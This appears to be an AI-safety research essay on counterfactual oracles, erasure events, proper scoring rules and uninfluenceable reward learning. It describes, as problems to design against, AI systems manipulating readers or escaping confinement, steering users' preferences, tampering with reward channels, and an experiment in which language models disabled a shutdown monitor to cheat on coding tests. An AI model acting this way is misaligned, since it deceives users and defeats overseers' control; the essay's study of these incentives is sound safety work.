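# Counterfactual Oracles and Erasure Events as a Way to Define Values an AI Cannot Influence

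## How scoring only unread answers removes the reason to manipulate

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied oracles as a way to get help from a system that might be far more capable than its users, without letting it act in the world directly. But an oracle still affects the world, because people act on its answers. If its score depends on what happens next, it has a reason to write whatever will cause events that raise its score.

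A counterfactual oracle is designed to remove the reason to manipulate readers. It earns a score only when a random event, called an erasure event, has hidden its answer from everyone. Nobody reads the scored answers, so the system gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on readers. It scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for questions about ordinary facts such as share prices. It might also be used for the harder task of giving an AI system a target made of human preferences that the system cannot influence.

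### Predictions that change what they predict

Predictions that affect their own truth are an old subject. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) starts with the prophet Jonah, who announced the destruction of Nineveh, after which the inhabitants repented and the city survived. A teacher who warns a student of failure may prompt enough study for a pass. A prediction can also make itself more likely to come true. If the Federal Reserve forecasts a recession, firms build fewer factories and a recession becomes more likely. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the scholarly debate back to Oskar Morgenstern in 1928, when the question was whether anyone could publicly predict social events at all. Machine-learning researchers now study the same problem as performative prediction.

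A self-confirming prediction comes true because people read it. Let $f(p)$ be the probability of an event once people have read the forecast $p$. A forecast is a fixed point if $f(p) = p$, meaning that it is still accurate after publication. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function in this example has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Any of these forecasts would be accurate once printed, so requiring accuracy does not settle which one the AI should give, and whatever does settle it also determines how likely a run is.

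Now suppose the AI is scored for accuracy, say by minus the squared error. At a fixed point the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for the other two, so the score favours the two extremes. Under the same reaction function, though, the best report is not a fixed point. If the AI announces a run with certainty, the run happens with probability 94.6%, and the expected squared error falls to 0.054, lower than for any other forecast. Because squared error favours predictable outcomes and a panic is quite predictable, a system optimised hard enough on this score would end up announcing bank runs, even though nobody had asked for them or given it any stake in banking.

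Giving an oracle more freedom in how it words its answers makes this problem worse because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, it may well land on the wording that makes its answer come true. A good forecast of a disaster, by contrast, leads people to prevent it, but a system scored on what happens after publication loses points for such a forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a more drastic case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible outputs, which they label $e$, would lead its readers to release it from confinement, after which it could collect the maximum reward. They assume that such an output exists, without arguing for it, because a design that works under that assumption also works when the danger is smaller.

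### The order of events

The design runs as follows.

1. People ask about some quantity $F$, for instance a company's share price in three months, and name in advance the source from which a machine will read its final value.
2. The oracle outputs an answer $o$.
3. A random draw outside the oracle's control decides whether the erasure event $E$ occurs. The probability that it does is the erasure rate.
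4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down. Only afterwards do people read the answer. This case is the read world.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated grader stores $o$, waits until the value of $F$ is known, and pays out a score for how close the answer came. This case is the unread world.

One question, its answer and its score make up an episode, and the episode closes when the score arrives.

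*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams (2019)* describes the draw as a coin flip. To profit from manipulation, a system needs a causal path from its answer, through the world, to its reward. The coin flip always breaks this path, because the reward is zero whatever happens if the answer is read, and the answer does not change anything if nobody reads it. The oracle still gets feedback on its accuracy from the unread cases.

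Levmore, writing about investment advisers and politicians, reaches a similar conclusion about testing people. If listeners respond to a forecast, its success or failure no longer measures the forecaster's skill, so the clean test is a series of unannounced predictions.

### What the score has to look like

The grader needs a formula that makes the oracle's true expectation its best answer. Statisticians call such formulas proper scoring rules. For forecasts in the form of probabilities, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution $Q$ can expect no higher score from reporting anything else, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the version for single numbers: $S(F, o)$ is proper if its expected value is highest at $o = \mathbb{E}(F)$.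 Any strictly convex differentiable function $g$ gives one:

$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o).$$

If $\mu$ is the expectation of $F$, the expected score is $g(o) + (\mu - o)g'(o)$, which is the height at $\mu$ of the tangent to $g$ at $o$. Because $g$ is strictly convex, it lies above each tangent except at the point where they touch. So the expected score never exceeds $g(\mu)$, and equals it only if $o = \mu$. Taking $g(o) = o^2$ gives a score of $2oF - o^2$, which equals $F^2 - (F - o)^2$. This is minus the squared error plus $F^2$, and the added $F^2$ makes no difference as long as the oracle cannot affect $F$.

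Not every natural-looking score has this property. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that squared error rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their beliefs, while absolute error rewards them for reporting the median. If a quantity has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 100, the best answer is 10 under squared error and 0 under absolute error. Gneiting also simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the exact process behind the prices and reported the true mean; another reported 0.05 every time. The constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Anyone who builds a target this way has to choose the score first, because the score determines which feature of the future the oracle's number refers to.

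The argument so far assumes that the outcome does not depend on the forecast. Without that assumption, a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees very little. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule there are reaction functions under which the best-scoring report is inaccurate, even when the influence of predictions is damped and there is only one fixed point. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors above 5 to 10% were common. Choosing a different scoring rule does not solve this in general, so the counterfactual design makes the outcome independent of the forecast again.

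### Why the best answer ignores its readers

The oracle's reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ equals 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it does not. Write $\varepsilon$ for the erasure rate, and suppose the answer has no effect on the draw. The expected reward for an output $o$ splits into the two cases:

$$\mathbb{E}(R \mid o) = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big(S(F, o) \mid E, o\big) + (1 - \varepsilon)\cdot 0.$$

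Read worlds contribute zero whatever the oracle writes, so a brilliant piece of persuasion and a blank page are worth the same there. That leaves the unread worlds. Since nobody in them has seen $o$, it cannot have moved $F$, and the distribution of $F$ is the same for every possible output. In particular

$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E) \quad \text{for every } o.$$

The expected reward is now $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}(S(F, o) \mid E)$, where $o$ is a prediction of $F$ and cannot affect it. Proper scoring rules work under this condition, so the best output is $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. The factor $\varepsilon$ reduces the reward but doesn't change which output maximizes it. An erasure rate of one in a thousand therefore favours the same answer as a rate of one in two, though it yields far fewer scored answers to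 learn from.

With squared error the result is more concrete. The expected reward becomes

$$-\varepsilon\left[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}(F \mid E) - o\big)^2\right].$$

The variance term measures how unpredictable the world is. In the bank example, the AI raised its score by shrinking this term, since a panic made the outcome nearly certain. Here the term is constant, so the oracle can improve its score only by moving $o$ closer to the truth about the world in which nobody reads its answer.

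The oracle no longer has a reason to choose the output $e$, for the same reason. Nobody sees $e$ in an unread world, and although it may persuade people in a read world, the episode has already ended with a score of zero.

The answers that people read are not scored, and they are informative only because the oracle has to answer without knowing whether people will read what it says. If it knew that they would read a given answer, every output would earn it zero reward, and it would have no incentive to choose the accurate one.

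People can also ask for several quantities in one episode, with the reward $I_E$ times the sum of the separate scores. Or they can ask for the most likely value $x$ of a discrete variable $X$ together with its probability $o$. Armstrong and O'Rourke then use $R = I_E\,S_g(I_{X=x}, o)$, where $I_{X=x}$ is 1 if $X$ turns out to be $x$, and require $g$ to be increasing. An honest probability has the expected score $g(o)$, so the oracle does best by naming the value with the highest probability. Squared error would fail here because an oracle could name an impossible value, give it probability zero, and get a perfect score every time. Subtracting the term $F^2$ was harmless when the question was fixed, but the oracle now controls that term through its choice of $x$.

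### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation holds only if episodes are closed, so the oracle must be myopic, maximizing only the current episode's score. Otherwise, an answer that is read and earns nothing now could still raise later scores, for example by leading people to ask easier questions. The derivation also requires a grader that nobody, especially the oracle, can tamper with, since altering the recorded value of $F$ would be an easier way to get a high score than predicting it.

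A machine must also be able to check the outcome without help from anyone who has seen the answer, which restricts the questions quite a lot. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The question yields useful information only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the result reaches the grader. The people running the oracle therefore have to pay for the trial in exactly the episodes where they get no advice. Armstrong later ran a contest for good questions to ask oracles, and had to remind entrants that each question must include an automated way of checking the answer.

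The erasure must also be complete. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and reading its answer, the first oracle is no longer predicting a world without oracles.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small experiment. They invented 26 companies whose profits range from 0 to 25 if nobody sees a prediction. If people see the prediction, investors and customers respond to it, and the company's actual profit is 60% of the predicted profit plus 70% of what it would have earned had nobody seen the prediction. The oracle was a plain neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company's identity as input, gave a predicted profit as output, and learned only from episodes in which an erasure had occurred.

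For the company with an unread profit of 6, the counterfactual oracle should output 6. Once people read this prediction, the profit becomes $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$, so the prediction is wrong by 1.8. A self-confirming prediction $o$ has to satisfy $o = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6\,o$, which gives $o = 4.2/0.4 = 10.5$. The same calculations for other companies follow.

| Unread profit | Oracle's answer | Profit once people read it | Squared error in the read world | Self-confirming prediction |
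|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 19.5 | 20.25 | 26.25 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 56.25 | 43.75 |

During training, the network's squared error fell to zero in unread worlds but not in read worlds. The set-up determines how much error remains. For a company with unread profit $u$, a fully trained network outputs $u$, but the actual profit in the read world is $1.3u$, so the squared error is $(0.3u)^2 = 0.09u^2$. The average of $u^2$ over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so the average squared error is $0.09 \times 212.5$, or about 19. More training cannot reduce this error, because the network is scored only on predicting unread profit, which it has already learned to do and which does not include people's reaction to the published figure.

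Training on read outcomes would have produced a different oracle. If the network were retrained each time on the profits that followed its last published predictions, its answers for the company above would go from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and approach 10.5, where the error is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining of this kind also leads to fixed points, or close to them, in their more general setting. Other ways of scoring read answers can produce more extreme results. If the grader used the rule $2oF - o^2$ in read worlds, the score for this company would be $8.4o + 0.2o^2$, which keeps rising as $o$ grows, so the best answer would be the largest number the oracle could output. In unread worlds, the same answer is best under that rule and under minus the squared error.

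The experiment provides only modest evidence. A small network fitted by regression to 26 numbers cannot search for persuasive answers, so the experiment does not test whether erasure restrains a system that can. It does confirm that training on erased episodes alone recovers the unread values, and it shows the drawback of training this way.

### The right answer about the wrong world

How much that limitation matters depends on what people want to know. Heitzig objects that someone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the reply, so the premise that nobody reads it is false from the moment of asking. His example is a founder who asks, with investors looking on, how likely her start-up is to succeed. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. With no information, the chance of success is 0.4. A counterfactual oracle would report 0.4, which stops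 being correct as soon as the founder and her investors act on it.

His remedy is to have the oracle report a set of values, picked by a rule fixed in advance so that the system has no choice to make. Under fairly mild conditions, the set is the interval from the no-information value to the fixed point that repeated asking would reach. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the set would run from 6 to 10.5. This better reflects what happens when people read the answer, but it is vaguer, and the system must estimate how people would react to answers it never gives.

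The Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals of its own, is meant to account for the effects of publishing its predictions without being rewarded for those effects. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, credit the earlier oracle research for part of their approach. In training, they would ask how probable an event would be if the system output a given number, and repeat the question for many different numbers. They concede that checking such answers accurately is an open problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rule out using the consequences of published predictions as a training signal. Where several self-confirming answers exist, separate code chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. Both proposals aim for a correct forecast of the world in which people have read the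 forecast, which the counterfactual oracle gives up.

This is a real loss for profits and bank runs, as Heitzig rightly argues, but for human values it looks more like what we want. Suppose $F$ is a verdict, meaning a recorded human judgement or choice, such as the mark out of ten that a particular person gives to a plan on a particular date. A machine can read the mark, so $F$ meets the formal requirement. If the system's own words could raise the mark from 6 to 7.8, few people would want it to aim for the 7.8, and fewer still would want it to aim for a self-confirming 10.5 on some longer scale. They would want to know what the person thinks when the system has not influenced them, which $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ estimates.

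The derivation does not rule out using a human preference as $F$, but it only covers a system that gives one answer and then shuts down. A system that serves people's preferences acts on the world continually, and usually on the same people whose verdicts define its target, so hiding a single answer does not hide everything the system does.

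## Checking whether a system can influence the values it is learning

A system that keeps acting on people while it learns their preferences can raise its score by changing those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that can either leave a user, Bob, alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. If the recommender's score is the sum of these ratings, the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him. Bob's ratings are sincere throughout, and the recommender never tampers with how they are recorded.

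Anyone who builds a target from human preferences needs to check, preferably before running the system, whether the system could move the target in this way. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for systems that learn a goal while pursuing it.

### Separating the facts from the system's behaviour

Suppose a system takes an action, sees an observation, and repeats this $n$ times. Its complete history, $h_n$, is the record of these actions and observations. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule it uses to pick actions. The environment $\mu$ determines what the system observes after each action, including how people would answer if the system asked them something. The system does not know $\mu$, so it starts with a prior $\xi$ that gives each possible environment a probability.

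A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each complete history. Here each reward function is one candidate for the goal that the system ought to have. A reward-learning process $\rho$ is a rule that turns histories into beliefs about the goal:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

Because $h_n$ contains the system's own actions, the system helps determine what it will later believe its goal to be.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on the environment. Formally, there has to be a distribution $\eta$, giving $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ for each environment, such that after every history

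$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

A system cannot influence the values it is learning if the right goal for each possible world can be specified without mentioning anything the system does. The system's belief about the right goal after any history is the average of those goals over the worlds its evidence still allows. Its actions can affect how soon it discovers which world it is in, but not which goal is right there.

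Unriggability is a weaker property. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$ be the average goal after a complete history, with each candidate weighted by its probability. The process is unriggable if, from any point $h_m$ that the system may have reached, the expected average goal

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. If it differs between policies, the process is riggable. Ordinary learning from evidence has this property too: a detective can expect the next witness to change her mind, but if she can expect it to change in a particular direction, she should have moved that way already.

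Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If we substitute the definition of an uninfluenceable process into the sum and average over the possible future histories, the expected probability of each goal is $\sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)\,P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$, which does not depend on the policy.

### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent always gives a definite answer, and the child adopts it. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so the banker goal $R_B$ yields a reward of 10 and the doctor goal $R_D$ yields 1. The three results below come from changing only the child's prior and keeping the learning rule fixed.

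| What the child believes beforehand | Average goal after asking the mother | Average goal after asking the father | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
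| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right goal is whatever both of them would say, and asking either one simply reveals it.

With independent parents the averages are the same, but there is no way to assign a right goal to each world. In one world, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If the mother has said banker, the child is certain of the banker goal even though the father might still disagree, so the banker goal must be right in this world. If the father has said doctor, the child is certain of the doctor goal, so by the same reasoning the doctor goal must be right in this world. The two goals cannot both be right, so no suitable $\eta$ exists.

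If the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can pick a career by choosing which parent to ask. A child who wants the highest payoff will ask the mother.

The same steps work for any proposed value target.

1. List the possible worlds, including the different ways in which people might respond to the system, and give each a probability.
2. Work out the average goal that the system would end up with under several policies, some of them manipulative. If two policies give different averages, the target is riggable.
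3. Write down the right goal for each world without referring to the system's behaviour. Check that the learning rule, after every possible history, gives the average of these goals over the worlds that remain. If some world would need two different goals, the system can influence the target.

Bob's recommender fails at step 2, because showing him conspiracy theories and leaving him alone lead to opposite goals. The test needs access to the learning rule, because a riggable and an unriggable process can produce the same overall reward and therefore the same behaviour.

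### Why unriggable is not enough

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and its goal is for the side it plays to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides, so that it would play white with the goal that black wins, or black with the goal that white wins. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent only needs to lose, which is much easier than winning. It therefore does best to swap, which defeats the purpose of the learning process.

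*Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post that defined the stronger property, gives a less dramatic example. An agent can wait for a human to choose between two goals or pick one at random. If the human was equally likely to choose either, picking at random leaves the average goal unchanged and saves the agent the wait, but whether the agent does what the human wanted is then a matter of luck.

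Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested that unriggability is like a treatment having no effect on average, and uninfluenceability is like a treatment having no effect on any individual. A drug that raises blood pressure in half of its patients and lowers it equally in the other half has no average effect, but it still affects every patient and could harm some of them.

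Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence has a similar gap. They count a policy as influencing someone if it changes the probability distribution over that person's future preferences, compared with a system that does nothing. Suppose Bob would have ended up wanting either of two careers with equal probability, and the system always turns him towards the one he would not otherwise have wanted. The distribution stays at fifty-fifty, so the system doesn't count as influencing him, even though it reverses his preference every time.

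Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable and uninfluenceable processes are equivalent, in a limited sense, if the set of possible environments is rich enough. For every unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average goal after every history, with a new prior that makes the same predictions about observations. The set of all deterministic environments is always rich enough.

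For the child with independent parents, the original four worlds suffice, but the goals become strange. If both parents would say banker, the right goal is $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$, and if both would say doctor, it is the reverse. If they would disagree, it is half of each. Once the mother has said banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B,$$

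as the original rule requires.

The uninfluenceable counterpart of a bad target can behave just as badly, because two processes with the same average goals have the same best policy. The chess player's counterpart, for example, also swaps its goals and throws the game. The construction only fits new goals to the old behaviour. A builder should therefore run step 3 with the goals that people intend, and distrust a target that passes only if some world is assigned a goal nobody intends, such as minus half a doctor.

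### Accepting a loss under every goal

A riggable process can lead a system to choose an action that is worse whichever goal is right, a problem that unriggable processes avoid. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Suppose that asking the mother now lowers the score by one point under either goal. Asking her then scores 9 by the banker goal and 0 by the doctor goal, while asking the father scores 10 and 1. The father is the better choice under both goals. But the child judges each choice by the goal it leads to, and so compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

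The best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss under every candidate goal. The best policy for a riggable process may also avoid such a loss, as the child's did before the extra cost, but only because of the particular goals involved. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if its candidate goals can be relabelled so that the best policy accepts such a loss. The relabelling must preserve mixtures, so that a goal halfway between two others stays halfway between them. A riggable process that causes no trouble now may therefore cause trouble after someone revises the list of goals, even if the learning rule stays the same.

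### Putting a default policy in place of the system

Most ways of learning from people are riggable or at least influenceable, because people respond to what the system does. Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any of them into an uninfluenceable one, and explain the idea with three instructions about an envelope.

Suppose people tell a new system to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. This target is uninfluenceable, because the system cannot change what was already written. If they instead tell it to maximize the reward that someone will write in an hour, the target is highly riggable, because the system can write the message itself. A third option is to tell it to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this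 about what people would have written without it.

To make this precise, choose a default policy $\pi_0$, such as doing nothing, and define the right goal in each environment by

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

For each possible world, the new process applies the original learning rule to the histories that the default policy would produce there. Its definition does not include the system's real policy, so the new process is uninfluenceable however bad the original one was.

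If the chess player's default is to leave its goals alone, heads means that white should win, whatever the agent does before the toss. The agent therefore gains nothing by swapping its goals, so it plays to win. Similarly, if the child's default is to ask the mother, her answer is the right one even when the child has spoken only to the father.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the construction to agents whose users correct the reward function while the agent is running. In its example grid, an agent collects rocks and diamonds by pushing them into a goal area. The agent's reward program initially favours rocks, which is a mistake. Visiting the user corrects it to favour diamonds, but the agent can also step on tiles that change the program directly. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets the most reward by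 setting the program to reward both and collecting both. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of going to the user and staying there. It can infer that the user would have corrected the program if it had followed that policy, so it collects diamonds.

An earlier version of this example also includes a fool who gives feedback. The default policy keeps the agent in the half of the map where it can meet only an expert, so the expert's feedback defines the goal. Choosing a default policy therefore means choosing whose feedback counts and in what circumstances.

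That choice matters more where people have no settled opinion. In the discussion below *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter doubts that people start with preferences about long-term outcomes detailed enough to act on, which would leave the system with nothing to discover. The default policy partly solves this problem, because how a mother would reply to a given question is a fact about her even if she has never considered it. But she might reply differently to another question, or on another day. Another commenter notes that some preferences stay the same under many counterfactuals while others depend heavily on the details. This is a particular problem for targets based on what people would value after long reflection.

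### Two agents and two parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies just to the north and gives a reward of 10 under the banker goal. A stethoscope lies just to the south and gives a reward of 1 under the doctor goal. Each turn on which the agent reaches neither object gives a reward of −0.1 under both goals, and the published totals also subtract 0.1 for the final move. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each goal a weight of one half.

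The standard agent used the original learning rule. The counterfactual agent had a default policy of walking east to the mother, so her answer counted as the right one. Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
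|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both doctor | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Either answer from each, independently | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| The same answer from both, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know that the mother would say banker. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent can be certain of the banker goal only if her answer is in its history, so it spends five turns getting an answer it already knows.

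When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent does best by never asking. Until it gets an answer, it gives the banker goal half the weight, so it values taking the money at $\tfrac12 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Under the doctor goal, which it knows either parent would confirm, taking the money is worth −0.1.

When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. This takes three turns and gives a payoff of 9.7 or 0.7, for an average of 5.2. Half of the time the mother would have disagreed, and the payoff measured by her answer is then −0.3, which lowers the agent's true average to 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

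Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers defined the correct answer. The mother's answer is correct only because they chose a default policy that goes to her. If they had chosen one that goes to the father, both agents in the third case would have asked him and averaged 5.2. The result with two doctors is stronger evidence, because the parents agree and the standard agent is wrong by either parent's answer.

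The experiments also made the counterfactual easy to work out. Each agent had 36 possible states, and in the first two cases its prior already specified what the mother would say. The experiments therefore show how the two learning rules change an agent's incentives, but they do not test whether a system could work out what real people would have said.

An uninfluenceable learning process also has a drawback, because people can't change its target. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never change. The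 agent then has no reason to resist people who want to replace the process, and they can do so if it causes problems.

### A fixed target can still lead to influence

An uninfluenceable target stops the system from gaining by moving the standard that judges its actions. The system may still change the person whose preferences set that standard. Carroll and colleagues examine a target that judges each moment by the preferences a person would have had by then if the system had done nothing:

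$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\,R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for a person's state of mind, $R_\theta$ for the preferences that go with it, $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the situation and the system's action at time $t$, and $\pi_0$ for doing nothing. For Bob this works well. Left alone, he would have gone on disliking conspiracy theories, so the system does not show him any.

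The example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, turns out worse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy, and without encouragement he never pursues it. He would keep this ambition if the system left him alone, so pushing him into poetry scores well on the target. Once he is a poet he hates it, and he rates each further step at −10. The system has changed Derek's preferences and made him miserable without changing its target.

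Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding any policy that alters how a person's preferences develop. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. Any target based on how people would have developed without the system also leaves out improvements to their preferences beyond that point. This is a drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people in ways they welcome.

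Everitt and colleagues point out two further limits of their counterfactual agent. It has no reason to tamper with its reward function, but it still gains from learning more about what people would have said, so it might interrogate them forcefully. It may also ignore real corrections. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase, and its owner tells it to keep away from the china. If the robot learns from what the owner would have said had it done nothing, it may disregard this instruction, because the vase would not have broken and the owner would not have given the instruction.

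### Observing the counterfactual or modelling it

Erasure events and default policies are both ways to find out what would have happened without the system's influence. Erasure provides real samples of this counterfactual, because people never see some of the system's answers. With a default policy, the system keeps acting as it judges best, so it has to model what people would have said if it had followed the default.

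According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual if people's feedback comes from causal mechanisms that work the same way in the real world and in the world where the agent follows its default. That is plausible for a user on a grid, but less obvious for someone whose years of relying on an AI adviser have changed how they make decisions. If the model is wrong about what this person would have wanted, no observation directly contradicts it, because the default case never occurs. Real erasures do expose an oracle's errors, because the oracle is scored on every unread outcome.

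One advantage of a modelled counterfactual is that nobody has to go without help. Another is that people can ask about situations they could never arrange, such as never having switched the system on.

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant of the counterfactual oracle in which erasure happens only in a planning world, a model that the oracle uses to choose its answer. People in the planning world always see a blank screen, and the oracle picks the answer that best predicts what happens there. It then displays that answer in the real world, where people can always read it.

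No episode is wasted, but the oracle has to predict how people react to blank screens without any records of them. Holtman suggests using records of people receiving an answer to some other question, since they learn as little about the current question from such an answer as from a blank screen. This seems reasonable for isolated questions, but it cannot remove the general effects on people of reading many answers, such as greater trust in the oracle. Holtman also interprets real erasures as exploration, meaning actions a learning system takes to gather data. A design could therefore rely on its model most of the time and erase a few answers to keep the model accurate.

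Holtman applies the same technique to an agent whose owners can send it a new reward function through a terminal. One action makes 10 paperclips. Another enters a new reward function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ whatever happens, and an agent that plans with the terminal's future signals would choose it. In the planning world, the current reward function stays in force forever, so taking over the terminal gains no reward and the agent makes paperclips. As with the envelope from an hour ago, the agent cannot influence the target, but it also does not plan for what its owners may want later.

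Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, combines sampling and modelling in a method for making agents accept changes to their goals. Each action $a$ comes in a version $a_0$, which rejects any update sent during the action, and a version $a_1$, which accepts it. The agent's reward for choosing version $i$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot I_{i=1},$$

where $Q(s, a_0)$ is the predicted value of the action under the original goal if the agent rejects the update, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting. The agent gets credit as if its goal had survived, so it has nothing to gain from fighting the update. To learn $Q(s, a_0)$, the agent needs experience of keeping its goal, so in training some of the updates that it accepts do not actually go through. A predictor generalizes from these cases to the rest.

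Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, giving them coding tests they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time, and the rate dropped to 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. Like the grid with two parents, this experiment provides evidence about incentives. It does not show how well a predictor learns from updates that fail to go through, because the models received their goal in words.

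A programmer can easily stop a goal update. But once a system has advised someone for a year, nobody can observe what that person would be like if they had never met it, so that has to be estimated with a model. People can still sample smaller cases, in which the system takes no action towards someone on one occasion and a machine records what that person chooses.

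## Building a preference target from cases the system did not touch

A counterfactual oracle can learn a person's preferences by predicting their verdicts. Suppose a pension provider runs an AI assistant that can move customers' savings into a new fund. The provider wants to know whether a customer would approve of the move without the assistant's persuasion. On a few randomly chosen occasions, a machine withholds everything the assistant has written to a customer, and the customer decides using a standard leaflet. The assistant's prediction of the customer's verdict earns a score only on those occasions.

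### From answers to verdicts

Each part of the oracle design has a counterpart here.

| Part of the design | Predicting a fact | Predicting a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A share price in three months, $F$ | A customer's verdict $V$: 1 for approval, 0 for refusal |
| Erasure event $E$ | Nobody sees the oracle's answer | The customer decides without seeing anything the assistant wrote |
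| Source for the grader | A price feed named in advance | A form with its wording and date fixed in advance |
| Best answer | $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ | $\mathbb{E}(V \mid E)$, the probability of approval without the assistant |

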